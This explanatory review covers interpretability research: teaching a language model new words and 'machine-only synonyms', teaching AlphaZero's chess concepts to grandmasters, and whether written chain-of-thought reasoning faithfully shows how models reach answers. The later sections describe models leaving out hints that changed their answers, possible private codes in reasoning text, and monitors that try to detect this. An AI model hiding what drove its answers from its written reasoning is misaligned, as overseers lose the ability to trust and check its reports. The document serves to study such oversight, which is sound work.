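Hewitt and colleagues largely concede the obvious objection that people can describe a new concept in existing words. English speakers can understand the Dutch word "gezelligheid", for example, as roughly a sense of warmth and cosiness, sometimes with friendship. But they argue that repeating the explanation every time would be tedious. The dispute is then mostly about efficiency, and whether a new word is worthwhile depends on how often people need the concept. For one conversation, explaining the concept in a paragraph takes less effort than teaching everyone a word.

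### How to teach a language model a new word

The objection also assumes that someone can find a description that works. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, compared new words with descriptions using Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. The method has six steps:

1. Freeze all the model's weights and add one new word to its vocabulary. The word starts with the same vector as an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single".
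2. Collect answers that show the concept. For short answers, a stronger model answers 700 questions briefly, three times each.
3. Add a request to each question, such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap.
4. Train only the new word's vector, so that the collected answers become more probable.
5. Ask the model what the new word means.
6. Replace the new word with the model's description and check whether the answers change in the same way. Hewitt and colleagues call this plug-in evaluation.

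In the simplest version of the fourth step, training minimises

−log *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *x* is the question with the new word and *y* is the collected answer. Hewitt and colleagues got better results with a formula that also makes the model's usual answers less probable. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. The training data contain no definition of the word, so a correct description in the fifth step has to come from the way the model processes the new vector.

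They measured a word's success by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour and the collected answers. Gemma's usual answers averaged 787 words and the collected short answers averaged 90, so a word that brought the average down to about 439 would close half the gap. A score above 100% means that the model went further than the collected answers.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single-word synonym |
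|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

### Do long descriptions do as well?

The new words have a higher average than the long descriptions, but the whole difference comes from one concept, the frequent use of "like". Without it, the new words average 90% and the long descriptions 92%, so existing language was good enough for most of these concepts.

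That is not very surprising, because the researchers chose concepts that already had English descriptions. They had to describe flattery in English to get flattering answers from the stronger model. A further test used five concepts from AxBench, the benchmark used to test feature labels, and these also had English descriptions. On four of them, the new word did about as well as the English instructions that had produced its training examples.

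One experiment used a concept that is harder to describe and has no everyday name. The researchers asked Gemini, a larger Google model, for many answers to the same question and kept those to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma's answers had this quality 67% of the time when the prompt contained a word trained on such answers, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. The experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because it didn't compare the word with a long description, but it is the best evidence here that a word can capture something people would struggle to put into a sentence.

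The researchers also trained this word together with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers, then asked for all three qualities at once. On a scale that combines the three success rates, the new words scored 0.48 and the examples 0.39. Examples worked better for short answers alone, with a success rate of 92% compared with 74% for the new words. The training data included requests for several qualities at once, so the model had practised combining these words. In another test, the words still combined fairly well when the model had learned each one separately.

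The long descriptions are less direct evidence that Gemma can explain its own vocabulary. Gemma answered twelve questions about each new word, and Gemini summarised the answers as an instruction. Gemini's summary could have drawn on the style of the answers as well as their content. If Gemma had replied to every question in one sentence, for example, Gemini could have identified the concept even if the replies made no sense. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

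A successful substitution doesn't prove that two expressions mean the same thing, either. The description for wrong answers included instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters, truncate answers and make spelling mistakes. It closed 127% of the gap, so it made the answers worse than the examples used to train the word. The score measures only how wrong an answer is, so a confident false statement and a random string can both score highly.

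### Words that work only on machines

Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma for synonyms of the new words. In an informal experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word for one-sentence answers. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma gave little more than a list of ingredients and the instruction to repeat.

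The word "lack" also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they reliably cause the same behaviour in machines but look odd or unrelated to people. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, so this doesn't show that "lack" would shorten the answers of other companies' models.

Any unusual word in a request might shorten answers. The main experiment partly tests this. Gemma also gave "record" as a synonym for its word for one-sentence answers, but asking for a "record answer" closed none of the gap, so the particular word matters. But "lack" may be less strange than it seems, since a person asked for a "lack answer" might guess that something should be missing from it.

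In stranger examples, asking for a "tiny" answer closed 24% of the gap towards wrong answers, and asking for an "unrivaled" one closed 25% of the gap towards flattery. Some of these words probably reflect how the training started. The new word for wrong answers began with the vector for "single", and Gemma listed its synonyms as "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The new word for frequent use of "like" began with the same vector, and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" itself. Gemma's synonyms may reflect what is left of the starting word more than what training added.

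Machine-only synonyms show that a description can work on the machine without informing people. If an engineer asked what a new word did and was told "lack", the substitution test would confirm that this was roughly right, but the engineer would still have no reason to expect one-sentence answers from the model. An automated check could approve thousands of such descriptions, and only a test with people would show that nobody could use them to predict what the model would do.

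The reverse problem affects advice. A user who asks for a "tiny" answer probably wants a short one, but may also get a less accurate one. The user didn't intend that effect and couldn't predict it from the word's ordinary English meaning.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The experiments with Gemma mostly involved teaching human concepts to a machine. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

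AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, guided by its network. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's activity, and that AlphaZero prefers a line because the line has more of some concept, or avoids more of it. If *z*⁺ₜ is the activity at step *t* of the preferred line and *z*⁻ₜ the activity at the same step of a rejected one, they looked for a vector *v* such that

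*v* · *z*⁺ₜ > *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step,

or the reverse for something AlphaZero avoids. Many vectors can satisfy this, so they chose one with few nonzero numbers. For example, if the preferred line gives the activity (3, 1) and the rejected line gives (1, 2), the vector (1, 0) separates them, with scores of 3 and 1.

Nobody has to name the concept before using the method. To check it, Schut and colleagues applied a similar method to known chess concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that increasing AlphaZero's activity along the resulting vectors made it better at puzzles that required those concepts. The vectors therefore affected its choice of move.

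To find advanced ideas, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, and searched only positions where the two disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Can another program learn it?** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished one in positions where the concept applied. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It had to improve, and they compared its progress with that of a version trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
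- **Is it new to people?** They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's positions than from the human ones. This removed another 27.1% of what remained.

Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The second filter measures novelty only indirectly. It shows that an idea is poorly represented in how AlphaZero's network encodes human games, but players may know ideas they seldom use.

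The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each got three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried these puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores don't identify the players.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
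|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and their total of correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of about 52. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. On average, the players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the error must be at least 0.3, given how many scores rose and fell. The improvement would still be more than twice the error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

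It is less clear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with top players, who look for such moves anyway. The early version of AlphaZero was also trained on random positions, a comparison that could separate the effect of learning specific concepts from a more general effect of training. The grandmaster study had no such comparison. If another group had studied unrelated AlphaZero games and improved just as much, the specific concepts would have made no difference. The scores may also underestimate what the players understood, because in the final phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

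In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the cover around the opposing king, then retreated it to the same square. Because of that weakness, it could later give up its queen for long-term gain. Players know how to provoke a pawn, but they rarely give up a queen without an immediate return. The grandmaster called the move "clever". The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and solved two of four afterwards.

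Another player did worse on a concept that involved gaining space on the board while behind in material. In one of the first puzzles, the player found AlphaZero's move but not every detail of the plan behind it. In a later puzzle, the player rejected the right move. Schut and colleagues think players may find such ideas difficult because they learn general principles, such as protecting the king early and not giving up valuable pieces, that people never taught AlphaZero.

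Nobody gave the grandmasters a name or description for any of the concepts, so if they did learn them, people can acquire a machine's concept from examples alone. Describing the concept is harder. Schut and colleagues describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would fit many other plans, and they admit that the examples of another have no obvious common element. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. For such a term to work, people who had learned the concept would have to agree on which new positions it applied to. The study couldn't test this, because each grandmaster studied a different set of concepts.

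## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Unlike AlphaZero, many language models write pages of reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. This reasoning, called chain of thought, looks like the symbolic account that people want from a machine, and researchers often treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

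People can mean three different things when they call such a text good reasoning:

- The text helps the model get the right answer.
- The text makes sense to a reader.
- The text faithfully reports the computation that produced the answer.

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. A reader can check every step. But if the model had memorised that 17 × 24 = 408, the steps would not have helped it reach the answer or shown where the answer came from. Conversely, a model could store useful intermediate results in a code that no reader understands.

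### The case against calling the text thought

The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) objects to calling the text a model writes before its answer "thinking". Its argument starts with how developers train these models. DeepSeek's R1, for example, wrote some text and an answer for each practice problem, and a program checked the answer. If the answer was right, training made both the text and the answer more likely. A text with two mistakes that cancelled out earned the same reward as a flawless one, so this stage of training didn't require valid steps.

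Models also learn from human writing, so "hmm" and "wait" in their reasoning may only imitate how people write when they work something out. R1's developers drew attention to an "aha moment", when the model seemed to realise something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that "aha" can mark a sudden change in a person's mind, but that a model has no such lasting internal state, and its next step differs only because its input has one more token. However, the computation that produced "aha" could still reflect a change in the answer the model was going to give. Researchers can test that by examining the network's activity.

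Kambhampati and colleagues leave open that the text may sometimes match the model's computation, but they think any match may be a coincidence, so users can't rely on it. R1's text is hard to test because it runs to pages of loose English, so several of the same researchers turned to a task in which a program can check every step.

### Training on search traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small language models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and gives each cell *n* a score:

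*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*).

Here *g* is the number of steps from the start, and *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. A cell 4 steps from the start, with the goal 3 columns across and 2 rows up, scores 4 + 5 = 9. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score off the list and adds its neighbours, until it reaches the goal. A trace is a record of these operations in order.

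Each training example contained a maze, its trace and the resulting path, so the models learned to write a trace before giving a path, much as R1 writes text before an answer. A program then replayed each trace and marked it invalid if, for example, a step explored a wall or removed a cell that wasn't on the list.

One model trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, generated by Wilson's algorithm. It solved 79.9% of new such mazes, and 2.3% of its correct paths came after an invalid trace. Another model trained on 500,000 grids with randomly scattered walls. It solved 56.2% of new grids, and 18.9% of its correct paths came after an invalid trace.

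A larger share of correct answers followed invalid traces when problems needed longer searches than those in training. A third model learned from traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes that needed traces in that range, 12.1% of its correct paths followed an invalid trace. It solved 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 48.2% of those correct paths followed an invalid trace.

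A single malformed step makes a whole trace invalid, and malformed steps were the most common error, so an invalid trace may still be mostly sound. Better evidence of unfaithfulness comes from responses where the trace followed the rules of A* but the model then gave a different path from the one the trace led to. This happened in 8.2% of all responses from the model trained on Wilson's mazes.

### Traces from the wrong maze

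Valmeekam and colleagues next shuffled the traces, so that each training example paired a maze and its correct path with the trace from an unrelated maze. The table shows the percentage of test mazes that each model solved. The first three kinds of maze have no loops, and the other two can have them.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
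| Wilson mazes, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Scattered walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Scattered walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they did better than the models trained on correct traces in nearly every test. With Wilson's mazes, swapped traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83%, and the model can't have achieved that gain by writing out a search of the maze in its trace. The results were similar when the researchers repeated the scattered-walls experiment with different starting weights and with a different shuffle.

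It is less clear why the swapped traces helped. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first and rose again as the share approached 100%, so they suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. They also speculate that the trace, added to the prompt, makes the problem more like the training data. Or any extra text may help a little, because a network does slightly more computation for each token it reads. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

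Further training that rewarded only correct paths improved the paths but not always the traces. For the model trained on scattered walls with correct traces, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The corresponding Wilson model also became more accurate, and about 98% of its correct paths on Wilson's mazes still had valid traces. The Wilson model trained on swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy, but none of its traces were valid.

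A longer text doesn't always mean that the problem was harder, although some researchers treat it as a sign that a model is working harder. On familiar mazes, the Wilson model wrote longer traces when A* needed more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On mazes with scattered walls, the correlation was 0.02. On 100 grids with no walls between the start and the goal, which hardly require a search, the model found only five correct paths and often wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that length is largely unrelated to difficulty, but the result for familiar mazes suggests that the two are strongly related within the training range, though not outside it.

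### Do the maze results apply to large models?

The small models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and their training data contained no English. Large language models start this kind of training after being trained on vast amounts of text in which words have consistent meanings, so traces that make no sense may hurt their performance more.

Valmeekam and colleagues also ran the experiment on Qwen3-8B, a much larger model already trained on ordinary text. They wrote the traces as English sentences and used 50,000 of Wilson's mazes. The table again shows the percentage of mazes solved.

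| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The table doesn't support the researchers' description of these results as largely consistent with those from the small models. The model did better with correct traces than with swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, and on four of them it did worse with swapped traces than with none. After training on correct traces, it also wrote a valid trace for every loop-free maze it solved. On two kinds of maze, its accuracy without traces was already too high for any trace to help much, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems before. On the depth-first mazes, where there was room to improve, only the correct traces helped.

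Other experiments with pretrained models support the sceptics. Kambhampati and colleagues report a question-answering study in which Llama and Qwen models did better after training on wrong intermediate steps than after training on correct ones. The evidence as a whole shows that intermediate text can help a model without making sense, but it does not show that the text large models write usually works this way.

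### Text as stored state

*State over Tokens* describes what the text does, if it isn't an explanation, by comparing the model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They would write down whatever they needed to continue, perhaps in abbreviations only they understood, and leave out most of the calculations they did in their head.

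A language model works in a similar way. If *S*ₖ is all the text so far and *M* is the model, each round adds one token:

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ),

where ⊕ means adding to the end. The text is the only thing that carries new information from one round to the next, since the model could recompute all its internal activity from it. Programmers call such stored information the state of a computation. A state has to contain what the next step needs, but it doesn't have to describe the previous one.

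The paper illustrates this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number by multiplying pairs of earlier ones and adding the products. For 42, the sum is 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14. The written list contains everything the program needs to continue, but it doesn't include these sums. A program that calculated two numbers per round and wrote down only the second would leave out even more.

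The program could also use written symbols that don't have their usual meaning. For example, it could add 10 to every number before writing it and subtract 10 after reading it. Its list would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. It would still calculate 42 correctly, but anyone who read the list at face value would be wrong about every number.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines written reasoning as faithful if information passes from the prompt to the answer through the text, instead of going straight to the answer. The text must determine the answer and include all the relevant information from the prompt, and changing the text must change the answer. The list of numbers with 10 added could meet all three conditions and still mislead a reader who didn't know the code.

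The Catalan example shows only that a model *could* use words in a private sense. *State over Tokens* leaves open whether language is special in this respect. Storing a 7 as "7" might be easiest for a model trained on human text, because a private code would take extra computation and depart from its training data. If so, the words would often mean roughly what they appear to mean, though they would still leave out much of the calculation.

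### When the text affects the answer

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that models had solved correctly, put an error into one written step, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. For example, they might change a 2 in a sum to a 7. If the final answer stayed right, the model had either ignored the error or corrected it.

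Google's Gemma-2-9B reached a wrong answer in only 3.9% of these tests on school mathematics problems, compared with 22.3% on multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy was 86.5% on the school problems and 57.9% on the harder reasoning tasks. The researchers used different kinds of error for different tasks, so they also compared numerical errors alone. On difficult arithmetic with many steps, these led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, about 16 times as often as on the school problems.

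The text therefore seems to matter more when a task is hard for the model. But a model may also follow a false step because it cannot detect the error, which is more likely on hard problems. The continuations that ended in a wrong answer repeated more of the inserted words and numbers than the others did, which suggests that the models were using them in something like their ordinary sense, not as a purely private code. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern as Gemma. In a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained specifically to reason, errors had less effect and the difference between easy and hard tasks was smaller.

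Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, left the text unchanged and examined when the answer was settled in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each text, they used a classifier to predict the model's final answer from its internal activity. They also cut the text short and made the model answer at once. Another language model judged whether the text so far indicated an answer.

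On the easier questions, the classifier could often predict the answer early, long before the text gave any sign of it. On graduate-level science questions, the text lagged much less. The researchers measured the difference in how fast the two methods' accuracy grew, with 0 meaning that they grew at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a considerable gap remained even on the harder questions.

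Part of this gap may come from writing style. A model that examines all four options before naming one will seem to be hiding an answer, even if it is still checking. But much of the text evidently made no difference to the answer. When Boppana and colleagues stopped the models once the classifier was confident, they saved up to 80% of the text on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

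The same study gives some support to the "aha moment". Sudden realisations and changes of direction appeared almost exclusively in responses where the classifier's prediction also shifted a lot, but the results were inconsistent on whether the prediction shifted at the point where those words appeared. An "aha" is therefore a sign that a question caused real uncertainty, but it doesn't reliably mark when that uncertainty ended.

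### Which steps matter?

Even if the text as a whole affects the answer, a reader may be unable to tell which parts do. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by having a model continue 50 times from the text before the step and 50 times from the text after it. If *V* is the share of continuations that reach the original answer without the step, and *Q* is the share that reach it with the step, the step's importance is

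*A* = *Q* − *V*.

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake and should check. The first check made no difference, but the second uncovered a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%, so its importance was 0.42. A reader would have had little reason to think that one sentence mattered more than the other.

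Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps in reasoning written by small Qwen3 models. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but scored far below the best score the accuracy of the measurements allowed. Extra training helped them a lot when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but only a little when it ended in a right one. The study didn't test human readers, who might do better or worse.

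This measure can miss steps that a model needs. Suppose a model can solve a long division problem only by writing out each stage, and always does so correctly. The probability of the right answer is then close to 100% before and after every stage, so each stage scores about zero even though the model needs it.

### What the text leaves out

Researchers often test faithfulness directly by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. They count the written reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it. Jia and Mu cite a study in which reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time. According to a research summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), models trained to reason still do better than others on some of these tests, but the comparison it describes used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

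Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. Because a network's computation is spread over many units, any short account in words leaves things out. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. The objection is fair for minor details but less convincing when the missing detail decided the answer, because a reader who doesn't know about the hint will wrongly expect the same answer without it.

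Written reasoning did much better in METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, gave three models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others hid it in a puzzle that the model couldn't work out without writing. In 21,272 runs with puzzle clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

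This standard is more lenient than the usual one, which requires the model to admit to using the clue. Suppose the clue is that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. A model might write that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the calculation is there, although the dream is made up. The reasoning would show a user how the model got from the clue to 23, but not why it did that calculation. By the stricter standard, the models weren't reliable even with hard clues.

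METR also had another language model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the solver had used one. It detected 99.3% of the cases in which the solver had, and correctly judged that the solver had not in 96.2% of the others. The detection rate was about 99% even for easy clues that the text often didn't mention. A reader can therefore work out what a model did from text that doesn't state it, for instance when an answer appears with no working that could have produced it. METR's prompts pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often than usual. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B, all from 2025.

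A model's written reasoning can leave out concepts that influenced its answer, as well as hints. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal concepts that five language models used when writing out their reasoning with those they used when answering directly. The two sets were generally similar. The researchers then removed the shared concepts from the models' activity and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Some concepts that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning, much as "spider" appeared in neither the question about webs nor the answer.

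### Readable for people or useful to the model?

Developers could try to train models to write more faithful explanations, but the text would then have to explain the reasoning to people as well as store the model's computation. *State over Tokens* points out that the best way to store a computation may be repetitive or obscure, while a clear English account may leave out information the model needs for its next step.

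Kambhampati and colleagues describe user studies that support this concern. Researchers trained smaller models on different kinds of reasoning text and asked people to rate the texts. The long, rambling texts from DeepSeek-R1 produced the most accurate models, but people rated them the least understandable and predictable. The texts people found easiest to follow didn't produce comparable accuracy. These ratings measure only how clear people found the texts. In another study, cited in *State over Tokens*, readers failed to identify which parts of a text had caused later parts. Kambhampati and colleagues also warn that written reasoning may become less readable as developers train models more heavily on final answers alone.

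According to the position paper, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the raw reasoning of their main models. This limits outside tests of the newest systems. OpenAI provides a summary instead, but in Palod and colleagues' study of false trust, summaries misled people just as the full text did. Someone who reads a summary has to trust both that it reflects the raw text and that the raw text reflects the computation.
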